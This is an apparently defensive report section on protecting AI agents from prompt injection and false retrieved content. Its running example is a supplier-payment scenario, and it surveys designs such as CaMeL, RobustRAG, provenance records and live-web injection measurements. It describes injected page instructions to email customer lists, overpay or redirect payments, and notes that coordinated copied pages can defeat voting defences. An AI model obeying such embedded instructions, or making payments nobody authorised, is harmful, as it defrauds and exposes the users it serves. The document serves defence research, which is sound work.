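$$\text{tools}=f(u),\qquad \text{values}=g(u,d)$$

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) developed CaMeL, a well-known design of this kind, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model writes a short program to carry out the user's request, without seeing any retrieved text. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the values the program needs from the retrieved text. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before every action. Microsoft's FIDES similarly tracks how information flows through an agent.

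*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tested a later design, Prudentia, on WASP. Prudentia stopped every attack, even when diversions from the user's task counted as successful attacks, and never had to ask a person for approval. It also completed more of the users' tasks than an ordinary agent in a similar number of steps, because the injected instructions often confused the ordinary agent.

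But WASP suits such designs unusually well, because an agent that only has to post a given comment or upvote a post doesn't need any information from the attacker's text. The revised task in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* is harder, because the agent must post one comment if the text mentions a serious loss of data and another if it doesn't. Separating data from control would still stop the attacker from making the agent delete the project, but the attacker could choose which comment the agent posts by falsely mentioning a loss of data.

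Research on the open web is even harder, because an agent often can't choose its next search until it has read the results of the last one. An agent that plans in advance must either allow for many possibilities or stop and ask when it finds something unexpected.

### The supplier payment with data and control separated

Suppose the furniture maker uses a design like CaMeL and asks it to pay Northgate £4,200 for the March delivery. The planning model hasn't seen any web pages. It writes a program with four steps:

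1. Read the amount from the invoice.
2. Search the web for Northgate's bank details.
3. Extract an account number from the page found.
4. Pay the invoice amount to that account.

Suppose the page tells any AI system reading it to email the furniture maker's customer list to an attacker. Even if this misleads the extracting model, the list won't be sent, because the model can't send email and the program has no step that does. An instruction to pay £9,000 also fails, because the program takes the amount from the invoice.

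An instruction to use a particular account number is different, because the program needs an account number from that page. If the extracting model follows the instruction and returns the attacker's number, the program will send the payment to that account. The fraudster's notice achieves the same result without an instruction. The extracting model reads the notice accurately and returns the number on it. The software then carries out the plan that the furniture maker's request called for and sends £4,200 to the fraudster.

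CaMeL's record of where values came from makes a further defence possible. The furniture maker could add a rule that the payment tool accepts only account numbers from the supplier file. The table compares the three arrangements:

| What the agent reads | Ordinary agent | Fixed plan | Fixed plan, with accounts only from the supplier file |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page with an instruction to email the customer list | May send it | Doesn't send it | Doesn't send it |
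| A web page with an instruction to pay £9,000 | May overpay | Pays £4,200 | Pays £4,200 only if the account is on file |
| A web page with a false account number | May pay the fraudster | Pays the fraudster | Stops and asks |
| A web page with the correct account number | Pays Northgate | Pays Northgate | Stops and asks |
| A supplier file with a false account number | Pays the wrong account | Pays the wrong account | Pays the wrong account |

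The rule blocks the fraudster's notice, but it also blocks Northgate's genuine page, because both numbers came from the web. A person will therefore always have to review a new supplier. The last row shows a more serious problem. If an earlier session saved the fraudster's number in the supplier file, or somebody filed an old PDF there, the number passes, because the rule checks where a number came from and not whether it is right.

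### Narrow permissions and confirmation

Permissions limit the damage from any failure, including failures that nobody anticipated. The furniture maker could deny its web search agent access to the bank and let a separate payment program pay only approved suppliers, up to £5,000 at a time. A hijacked search agent could then return a wrong answer but couldn't move any money.

*ceLLMate* (2025) proposes restrictions of this kind for agents that use a browser. It tests them with scripts that directly carry out WASP's 12 GitLab attacks, such as creating an access token for the attacker. The test is demanding because it assumes the attacker already controls the agent completely. The result therefore doesn't depend on how well the model resists instructions, and it will still hold when attackers find better wording.

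Narrow permissions also block legitimate work. For example, an agent that can pay only approved suppliers can't buy a saw blade from a new shop. Users whose requests are refused too often may grant broad permissions and leave them in place.

Confirmation lets the agent keep a wider range of tools but requires it to ask before using them in ways that matter. Google includes a confirmation step among its defences for Gemini, along with classifiers and the removal of suspicious links. OpenAI tested a written policy that tells its models when to stop and ask, using simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. These weren't tests of injection, but they measured whether the models made payments that nobody had authorised:

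| Model | Unauthorised transactions without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy helped the older model much more, because GPT-6 Astra already made far fewer unauthorised payments. The remaining 4.3% shows the weakness of relying on a model to decide when to ask for approval. A payment program that blocks every transfer the furniture maker hasn't approved doesn't have this weakness, because nothing the agent reads can change the program.

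The person approving a payment still needs to see the account number and something to compare it with. The message "Pay Northgate Timber £4,200?" shows neither. A more useful message would show the account number, the page it came from and the number used for the last payment.

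## Tests of source checking and provenance records

An approval message that shows where an account number came from helps only if its reader can tell a good source from a bad one. Researchers have built systems that attempt this automatically by giving some sources more weight, comparing pages with information from the model's training, or choosing the answer that most pages support. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) groups such defences by stage, from the search itself to tracing a wrong answer back to its source. Most of the trials used small models and questions with short factual answers, so they are better evidence of which attacks a method withstands than of how well it would protect a current agent.

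### Weighting pages by source

The simplest method multiplies how well a page matches the question by a fixed score for its type of source:

$$\text{score}=\text{match}\times\lambda$$

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, set $\lambda$ at 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. They tested the reranking on 120 health documents, ten of them false, using ten questions with five results each. Of the 50 results, the number of relevant documents rose from 24 to 36, while the number of false documents fell from 16 to 14.

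The method therefore improved relevance much more than it reduced the number of false documents, which rose on two of the ten questions. The test was also easy, because every false document carried an accurate label such as "AI-generated". When the researchers gave false documents the labels of better sources, the weights were less effective against them.

Fixed weights work badly for a small supplier. Northgate's own website would probably count as "unknown", with a weight of 0.35, so a 0.9 match with the question would give it a score of 0.32. A trade directory that counted as an organisation's report would have a weight of 0.70 and would score 0.42 with a match of only 0.6, even if it listed the account number with two digits swapped.

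Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate the weights instead of assuming them. Their system asks every source the same set of test questions and gives each source one vote. It then works out $w_i$, the share of source $i$'s answers that matched the winning answer, and gives the source a new weight:

$$v_i=Nw_i-1$$

Here $N$ is the number of sources. The system repeats the vote with the new weights until the weights stop changing. With five sources, one that matches the winning answer 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.5 and one that matches it 40% of the time gets 1, so one good source can outvote three poor ones. Hwang and colleagues report that this method consistently beat the alternatives, including a plain majority vote, on artificial sources with different error rates.

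A fraudster could get a high weight from this system by publishing mostly correct information. For example, a site that copies 199 correct facts about timber merchants and falsifies one account number is 99.5% accurate. The system also measures accuracy by agreement with the winning answer, so sources that share the same mistakes can raise one another's weights.

### Corrective retrieval

Another approach grades the retrieved documents before the model uses them. In *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), a small evaluator scores each document's relevance to the question. If at least one scores well, the system keeps the useful parts. If they all score badly, it discards them and searches the web. If the results fall in between, it keeps the useful parts and also searches the web.

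*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) rebuilt the system from free components. The rebuilt system correctly answered 54.4% of 1,385 questions about obscure subjects, compared with 51.4% for a system that simply used the top document. On science questions, the scores were 85.2% and 84.8%. Both gains are small and come from a single run.

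The evaluator appears to check whether a document is about the right subject, mostly by matching names. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score of an article about him and lowered that of a text about mitochondria. Yalavarthi looked at only nine such cases, but the results for questions about religion fit the same explanation. The evaluator usually approved at least one document for these questions, but the system answered only 5% of them correctly.

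Corrective retrieval deals with a common problem, searches that bring back the wrong subject. It would not catch a fraudster's notice about Northgate's new bank details, because the notice has the right name in the right place.

### Comparing pages with the model's own knowledge

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) at Google developed *Astute RAG*, a system that uses the model's memory as one more source. The model first writes a passage from memory about the question, or nothing if it has no reliable information. It then labels each passage as remembered or retrieved, groups the passages that agree, and drops the irrelevant ones. Finally, it proposes an answer for each group and picks the one that seems most reliable. In one example, the model's memory gave the wrong actor for a part in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, but four retrieved documents named Jason Lee, and the system correctly chose him.

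Wang and colleagues tested Astute RAG on about 1,000 questions with real Google results. On 19.2% of the questions, the model's answers with and without retrieval conflicted and one of the two was right. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the answer from the retrieved text in the rest, so always trusting the same source would give the right answer only about half the time. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80% of the conflicts.

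| Model | Memory only | Ordinary retrieval | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5% | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3% | 53.7% | 59.2% |

The method improved on ordinary retrieval while using less than 5% more text. But the bad results in the main test were ones Google happened to return, and nobody had written them to defeat the system.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, later tested Astute RAG against an attacker who injected an instruction into the top result of ten. On questions about recent news, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B with Astute RAG fell from 66% to 3%, while the same model with no defence still scored 48% under the same attack. GPT-4o-mini with Astute RAG fell from 60% to 45%. Asking a model to reason about its sources gives an injected instruction more steps to interfere with, which may be why the smallest model did so badly.

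Since no model is likely to know Northgate's account number, Astute RAG would have only the pages to compare with each other.

### Answering from each page separately

In ordinary retrieval, the model reads all the pages in the same context, so one bad page can affect how it reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question from each page separately and then combining the answers.

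If there are only a few possible answers, the system can take a vote. Suppose the furniture maker's agent has ten pages that might show which account belongs to Northgate. Seven support account A, one supports account B, and two support neither. A fraudster replaces two of the seven with pages that support B. Account A still wins, five to three.

In general, if A has $a$ votes and B has $b$, replacing $t$ of A's pages leaves $a-t$ votes against $b+t$. A is safe as long as

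$$a-b>2t$$

In the example, the lead of six withstands two replacements. Three would produce a tie at four votes each, and four would put B ahead. The wording of the fraudster's pages makes no difference because each page gets one vote, however persuasive it is.

Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to answer from the keywords alone. In the tests on short questions, when all ten pages produced an answer, a keyword had to appear in at least two answers, so a false number from a single page could not get through. The requirement fell with the number of answers, and when only five pages produced one, a single appearance was enough. A false number from one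 page could therefore get through on a subject that few pages cover, such as an obscure supplier.

Xiang and colleagues could prove for some questions that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten retrieved pages. They call the share of such questions certifiable accuracy. For Mistral 7B on 100 questions about recent news, it was 38%, which is a guaranteed minimum under such attacks. Without an attack, the defended model answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for the undefended one. In actual attacks with one bad page, the defended model answered 72% correctly, and false passages succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 80% without the defense.

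RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval. The keyword version also lowered Mistral's quality score on a biography-writing task from 78.4 to 64.8, because a list of keywords loses much of what the pages contained.

Reading pages separately also fails when no single page has the answer, as in the *DRNOISE* tasks. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions answerable from one passage. They suggest splitting harder questions into parts.

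### Successors to RobustRAG

Shen and colleagues keep the separate answers but use them only to decide which pages to trust. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, and the main model reads those pages in full. If two sets are equally large, the system picks the one with the higher-ranked pages.

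The new method avoids most of the loss of detail. With GPT-4o-mini, its biographies scored 80.1 without an attack and 77.9 with an injected instruction in the top result, compared with 61.2 and 60.4 for RobustRAG. On the Natural Questions dataset, the same attack cut an undefended system's accuracy from 66.6% to 31.2%, and the new method's from 66.0% to 59.6%.

With a perfect contradiction checker, the method would keep exactly the honest pages whenever they were in the majority. For a checker that makes mistakes, Shen and colleagues' proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages. They also assume that high-ranked pages are harder to corrupt, because search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades. This second assumption is reasonable for a search about bestselling cars, but a page written for the query "Northgate Timber bank details" may have almost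 no competition for first place.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for outliers without comparing the answers. A separate model reads the question alone and then with each document, and the system measures how much each document changes the model's internal representation. It removes what the changes have in common, finds the centre of what remains and discards documents whose changes are far from that centre. The table compares RAGSentinel with other defences for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, with one planted passage among the ten retrieved. TrustRAG reconciles the passages with the model's knowledge, and CrAM checks whether the documents are consistent.

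| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, one false passage | Attack success rate | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 56% | 38% | 0.49 |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 68% | 6% | 3.15 |
| Astute RAG | 80% | 71% | 14% | 2.29 |
| TrustRAG | 81% | 80% | 9% | 2.80 |
| CrAM | 75% | 64% | 29% | 1.22 |
| RAGSentinel | 71% | 68% | 3% | 0.99 |

RAGSentinel had the lowest attack success rate, but TrustRAG's accuracy under the same attack was 12 percentage points higher. On these figures, TrustRAG would be the better choice for general research. For payments, the attack success rate matters more, because a missing answer means making a telephone call, while a fraudster's answer could cost £4,200. Quan and colleagues call their system's accuracy without an attack competitive. That seems generous for this model, because on another dataset, MS-MARCO, accuracy without an attack fell from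 86% to 72%.

*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) splits the retrieved pages into single-sentence claims and uses a model to judge which claims support or contradict each other across pages. It scores each claim by how many others support it, with small adjustments for the website's reputation and the claim's relevance to the question. It also searches for evidence against the leading claims. It then removes claims that don't fit with the rest. If too many contradictions remain or the claims come from too few websites, it ignores the search results and answers from memory.

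When half the passages contained errors, MIRAGE raised GPT-4o-mini's average score for factual accuracy from 53.9 to 83.4. When every passage contained errors, the model scored 39.9 with ordinary retrieval, 75.9 from memory alone and 78.0 with MIRAGE. Almost all of the benefit in the second test came from ignoring the passages, and an agent that ignored them would have no account number for Northgate.

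### Copied and coordinated pages

All of these voting methods assume that only a limited number of pages are bad and that most of the useful ones are right. The tests usually satisfy both assumptions easily. In *PRA-RAG* (2026), another method with a proof, the default setting makes one of eight retrieved texts false (20%, rounded down). When five of ten passages are bad, RobustRAG's certifiable accuracy drops to zero, and RAGSentinel's accuracy on Natural Questions dropped to 31% with Mistral 7B as the answering model.

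Eletter and colleagues' method relies on false statements contradicting each other. They are likely to do so when errors arise separately, as they probably did in the test, where a model put errors into existing passages. But a fraudster who can publish one page can usually publish six with the same false account number, and the system then removes the true page as the outlier. Counting websites instead of pages adds only the price of a few domain names to the fraudster's costs.

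Voting can also fail without any fraud. Suppose that each of ten pages has a 20% chance of giving a wrong number. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least half the pages are wrong is 3.3%. If all ten pages copied the same document, the chance is 20%, the same as for a single page. After Northgate changed banks in January, seven directories may still have listed the closed account from the old PDF while only Northgate's own website listed the new one, in which case a vote would have chosen the closed account by seven to one.

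The trials of warnings in SearchGEO and MisKnow-Agent showed that asking an agent to look for independent sources only partly solves the problem. The agent also needs a record showing that the seven directories have one origin.

### Records of where a claim came from

The most basic record is a few labels stored with each passage. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes an assistant that stores each passage's web address and source type. It searches official university websites first, then a checked list of common questions, and turns to community forums only if neither gives a good match. The furniture maker could do the same with its supplier contracts, Northgate's website and trade directories. The labels should include the issuer, the date the issuer published the information and the date somebody last confirmed it.

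A link from each claim to its evidence records, for example, which line of which page the account number in a payment request came from, so a person can check that line without repeating the search.

Neither record shows where the page got its information. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, provides a common vocabulary for recording such histories. It describes entities, such as a document or a number, the activities that used or produced them, and whoever was responsible. PROV calls the responsible party an "agent", which can be a person, a company or a program. A record for Northgate's account number might contain these statements:

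- The number in the payment request was derived from a directory entry.
- The directory entry was derived from a PDF dated 2023.
- The PDF was attributed to Northgate Timber.
- The furniture maker's AI agent carried out the search that used the directory entry.

If all seven directories published such records, software could trace them to the same PDF and count them as one source instead of seven. It could also detect that the PDF was older than the page on Northgate's website. But PROV only supplies the vocabulary for these records. Directories have little reason to admit that they copied, and a fraudster can fake a provenance record as easily as a number.

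### Signed records and what they prove

Digital signatures make a record hard to forge or to alter without detection. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for attaching signed histories, called Content Credentials, to files. People mostly use them for photographs and video, but the standard also covers PDFs.

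The program that creates or edits a file writes down facts about it, such as the date and the tool. It computes a hash $h$, a short code that changes if anything in the protected part of the file changes, and signs the facts and the hash together with a private key. Anyone can then check two things:

$$H(\text{file})=h\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Verify}(\text{public key},\,\text{record},\,\text{signature})=\text{true}$$

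The left equation shows that the protected content has not changed since it was signed, and the right one shows that the holder of the matching private key signed it. A certificate connects the key to a name, and the checking software has to determine whether to trust the organisation that issued it.

So a valid signature establishes origin and integrity, provided that the signer kept the key safe and the certificate names the right party. It doesn't establish that the content is true, as some cases involving Northgate show:

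| File | Signature check | Account number |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate's current notice | Valid, signed by Northgate | Right |
| Northgate's notice, with a digit changed after signing | Fails | Wrong |
| Northgate's old PDF | Valid, signed by Northgate | Closed account |
| Fraudster's notice, signed with the fraudster's own certificate | Valid, signed by somebody else | Wrong |
| False invoice signed from inside Northgate's hacked system | Valid, signed by Northgate | Wrong |
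| Northgate's current web page, unsigned | No signature | Right |

The hacked system is the hardest case, because criminals with as much access as those in the Australian invoice fraud might also be able to sign files. A file signed with the fraudster's own certificate is easier to deal with, but only if the agent compares the signer's name with the supplier's instead of relying on a "valid" result alone.

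Signatures would still stop a criminal who alters a genuine invoice on its way to the furniture maker, but only if the software checks the original file. A search tool that passes only extracted text to the model drops the signature, so the tool would need to check it first and attach the result to the text.

### Whether models use provenance

An agent may ignore the provenance records it receives. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) added different kinds of information to retrieved passages and measured the effect on answers. The researchers inverted every confidence score, so that reliable passages appeared unreliable and vice versa. Accuracy didn't change at all, so the models were evidently not using the scores.

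Adding source details to the passages' labels raised the score on multi-step questions by 0.049, although no answer explicitly used the source. About 40% of that gain came from removing a distracting identification number at the same time. The paper suggests that credible names may make a model more willing to answer from memory when the passages are insufficient. On another dataset, where the passages did contain the answers, the source details lowered the score by 0.040.

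Dates were more useful. Adding the period during which a fact was valid raised the score by 0.235 with the researchers' own dates and by 0.080 with less precise dates from Wikidata, a public database. Start and end dates for each account number would therefore probably help the furniture maker's agent more than a reliability score. However, the models in Ouyang and colleagues' study often chose outdated passages even when they could see when each was last modified.

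Other evidence on source labels is also discouraging. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which used mostly artificial documents, found that models have difficulty judging documents by where they come from, though the task seems simple. In Astute RAG, removing the labels that separated memory from retrieved text lowered Gemini's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

It would be safer for the payment program to check the most important records itself, such as an account number's end date and the name of its signer.

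### Whether cited pages support the claims

Citations are the form of provenance that most users see. A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that most tests of research agents check whether the source supports the claim, but not whether the address is real.

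Two tests measured how well AI systems cite their sources. In one, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. At 78%, 11 of the citations in a 50-citation report would not support the text. In the other, which used 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

Longer lists of citations aren't necessarily more accurate. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research averaged 111 supported citations per report, far more than any other system, but a larger share of Perplexity's citations were accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual support was the weakest point for every provider and got worse as the models searched more. Checking that a few links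 open would not reveal this problem.

A model may cite a page that supports its answer without having used that page to produce it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) distinguished between claims that six models had drawn from a page and claims they had already memorised. Without the pages, the models still produced the same detail for 33% to 84% of the memorised claims, depending on the model. For those claims, the citation shows that a page supports the claim, but not where the model got the information. If the memorised fact is out of date, correcting the cited page might not change the answer.

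Signals measured while the page was in the prompt could not separate the two kinds of claim. Comparing the model's behaviour with and without the page worked better, though it requires running the model again. The test also specified exactly which words to examine, so the method would probably do less well in ordinary use.

A number the model never memorised, such as Northgate's, probably did come from the cited page. If that page is the fraudster's notice, the citation still passes all these tests, because the link works, the page is about Northgate's bank details, and the false number on it matches the one in the payment request.

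## Measurements of the live web and audits of AI assistants

In most of the experiments so far, researchers made sure that a bad page reached the agent. The risk to the furniture maker also depends on how often an agent would come across such a page in ordinary work. Estimating that risk requires knowing how much bad content exists, how often searches return it, and how often it changes an answer. No study has measured all three on the same sample, and one can be low while another is high.

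### Instructions on ordinary web pages

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) for instructions to AI systems. They relied mainly on the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Common Crawl contained 9,681 of those pages, or about eight in every million addresses. The rest came from two catalogues of internet servers that the researchers searched for additional examples, so those pages can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

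Few of the injections were attempts to rob anyone. The researchers sorted them by purpose, and some had more than one:

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Forbidding the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Finding out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replacing the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
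| Stealing secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

Many of these injections appear to be part of a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their pages. More than three-quarters were in the site's own content, not in visitors' comments or posts. The disruptive group includes 157 injections with destructive commands, such as one to delete a database table. The categories do not include redirected payments.

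54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections found, so a simple filter could catch nearly all of those. But Khodayari and colleagues searched for known kinds of wording, which would make the injections they found more alike than the ones they missed. Their method could also miss instructions in other languages, in images, or on pages that a site shows only to AI agents. They therefore call their count a lower bound. It also leaves out misleading documents, such as the fraudster's notice.

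Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. An agent that reads about a small timber supplier may therefore encounter more injections than one that reads the national news. Injections also tend to stay up, since 65.8% of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already had one in that copy.

### Why page format changed compliance

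About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page. About half of all the injections were in headers. An agent that receives only a page's text normally wouldn't see an instruction in a header, so many of these injections can't reach many agents.

To test what happens when a model does receive the page, the researchers asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each containing a different injection. Each model read every page in four formats, which gave 5,200 trials. The researchers checked the results by hand and found that the models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

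| Format of the page | Followed the instruction | Trial ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate for any group was 8%, for small open models reading plain text. Khodayari and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the page's code, which shows a model whether an instruction is inside a comment or in white letters on a white background. In plain text, the instruction sits among the ordinary sentences and looks like part of the article.

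The errors make the code formats look safer than they are, because long pages overflowed some models' contexts before the models could follow any hidden instructions. Excluding the failed trials raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below 3.9%. This adjustment is rough, since the small models followed the instructions most often and also had the most trouble with long pages. The snapshot is a fairer comparison because it caused few errors, but it may have omitted some of the hidden text, in which case the models had fewer instructions to follow.

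Summarising is also a mild test because the models had no tools, so an instruction to delete files could at worst spoil a summary. The low rates agree with those in *BrowseSafe++* before an automated attacker revised the instructions. Most people who write injections for the live web don't seem to have made such revisions yet.

### Google's sweep and security companies' reports

Google ran a similar search on several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, used its Gemini model to check whether each match was out of place on its page, and then had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection contain many examples of it.

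The genuine cases included pranks, requests to add context to summaries, and self-promotion by businesses. One page contained text meant to lure AI readers to a second page that never finishes loading. Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it gave was a website author's experiment. A few pages contained commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought these commands were unlikely to work. Google did not find significant numbers of the advanced attacks that researchers had already published.

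Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no count for either month, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The editions also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that. I would not base a forecast on the 32%, though Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

The two studies do little to confirm each other because both searched Common Crawl with lists of known phrases. They would both miss the same things, including most social media posts.

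Security companies can see some of what the archive lacks. Khodayari and colleagues mention a Palo Alto Networks report of disguised injections and injections that a page generates as it loads. Such a report is good evidence that somebody is using a technique, but poor evidence of how often. The company chooses which cases to describe from those its systems happened to observe, and it sells protection against them. Neither Palo Alto Networks nor Google estimated what share of the web contains injections.

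### What searches return

An agent reads pages that a search has matched to its query, not a random sample of the web, so eight in a million is not its chance of meeting an injection. On subjects that propagandists care about, the share of slanted pages in the results can be much higher than the 4.3% of low-quality sites that Dong and colleagues found with ordinary queries.

In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) took 20 themes from Russian state media, such as the claim that sanctions are ruining Europe's economy. They wrote one neutral and one slanted query for each, translated them into nine languages, and ran them on Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo in January 2024. Trained annotators read a sample of 2,183 results and judged that 18% supported the theme. The share ranged from 8% in Hindi to 36% in Russian.

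Slightly more than half of the sample came from the slanted queries, which probably raised the figure. The figure also doesn't measure the share of false pages, since one of the themes is that the United States seeks global dominance, and an honest opinion article might well agree with that. Agreement between annotators was only moderate.

A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the pages that supported a theme, because many were on mainstream sites. About 20% of the pages from news outlets supported a theme. An agent that blocks the listed sites would still read most of this material.

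Some AI systems cite more credible sources than a search page lists. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries over 40 days and collected the 7,583 AI summaries that Google displayed above the results. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in the summaries averaged 0.73, and those on the first page of results averaged 0.61. Nearly 30% of the cited sites were not on that first page. The scale had no score for about 40% of the citations and half of the first-page links, which makes the gap less certain.

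### Errors that don't come from the sources

Xu and colleagues split the summaries into 98,020 claims and had a model compare each with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims: they didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. Whether a claim had support was largely unrelated to the quality of its sources.

The 7.0% may be somewhat too high because the researchers did not collect text from YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, which were among the most cited. A claim whose only source was a video would therefore count as unsupported. About half of the queries were about sport, which limits how far the results apply to health or business.

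On medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) estimated that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements it could check in Google's summaries, give or take about 12 percentage points. The two studies used different software to judge support, and *Does the Citation Matter?* corrected its results because its software was stricter than human reviewers. Some of the gap between 57% and 89% may therefore come from the scoring rather than the medical subject matter.

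In an audit of an AI assistant, a wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of a bad input, because the assistant may have misreported a good page.

### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC, is the largest audit of AI assistants' answers about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, drawn from ones audiences had asked, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

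They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. One assistant had a large effect on these averages:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 34%.

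For an agent that acts on what it reads, the 20% for accuracy is more relevant than the 45%, because an answer with no source could count towards the 45% even if every statement in it was true.

Some of the problems seem to start with the input. When the journalists set sourcing aside, they still found significant problems in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which changed as rescuers worked. The rate was 9% for answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. Gemini also answered a serious question about Elon Musk with material from a satirical Radio France programme. The link it gave led to a British newspaper's video, which contained none of the information.

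The study has several weaknesses as a measure of ordinary use. The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their own material where possible. Few people would do this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. Journalists were judging how assistants treated their own employers' work, and the EBU used the results to call for regulation. The study also did not compare the assistants' answers with answers people found themselves through a search engine.

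BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of the assistants' answers in the first study and 37% in the second. Refusals fell from 3% to 0.5% between the two studies.

There seems to be no later edition, since the EBU was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The answers are now about 18 months old, so the rates for current assistants could be quite different.

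### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, audits chatbots by asking them about ten claims it knows to be false. Dataconomy (2025) describes three versions of each question: a neutral one, a leading one that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious one written to get around the chatbot's safeguards. An audit of ten chatbots therefore produces 300 answers.

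According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), chatbots repeated the false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The headline leaves out a large change in refusals. NewsGuard's figures, as quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, show that chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025. NewsGuard sorts answers into repeating the claim, declining and debunking, so the share of debunks follows by subtraction:

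| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots gave more false answers in 2025 than in 2024, but also more correct ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the net scores are nearly equal, at 33 for 2024 and 30 for 2025. For an agent with a payment tool, the 2025 results are much worse, because a wrong answer does far more harm than a refusal.

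Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) gives web access as another reason for the rise. Searching the web made the chatbots more useful for some questions but exposed them to more falsehoods on others. NewsGuard's overall rate can't show how much of the rise web access explains, because it doesn't separate claims a chatbot found on the web from claims it learned in training.

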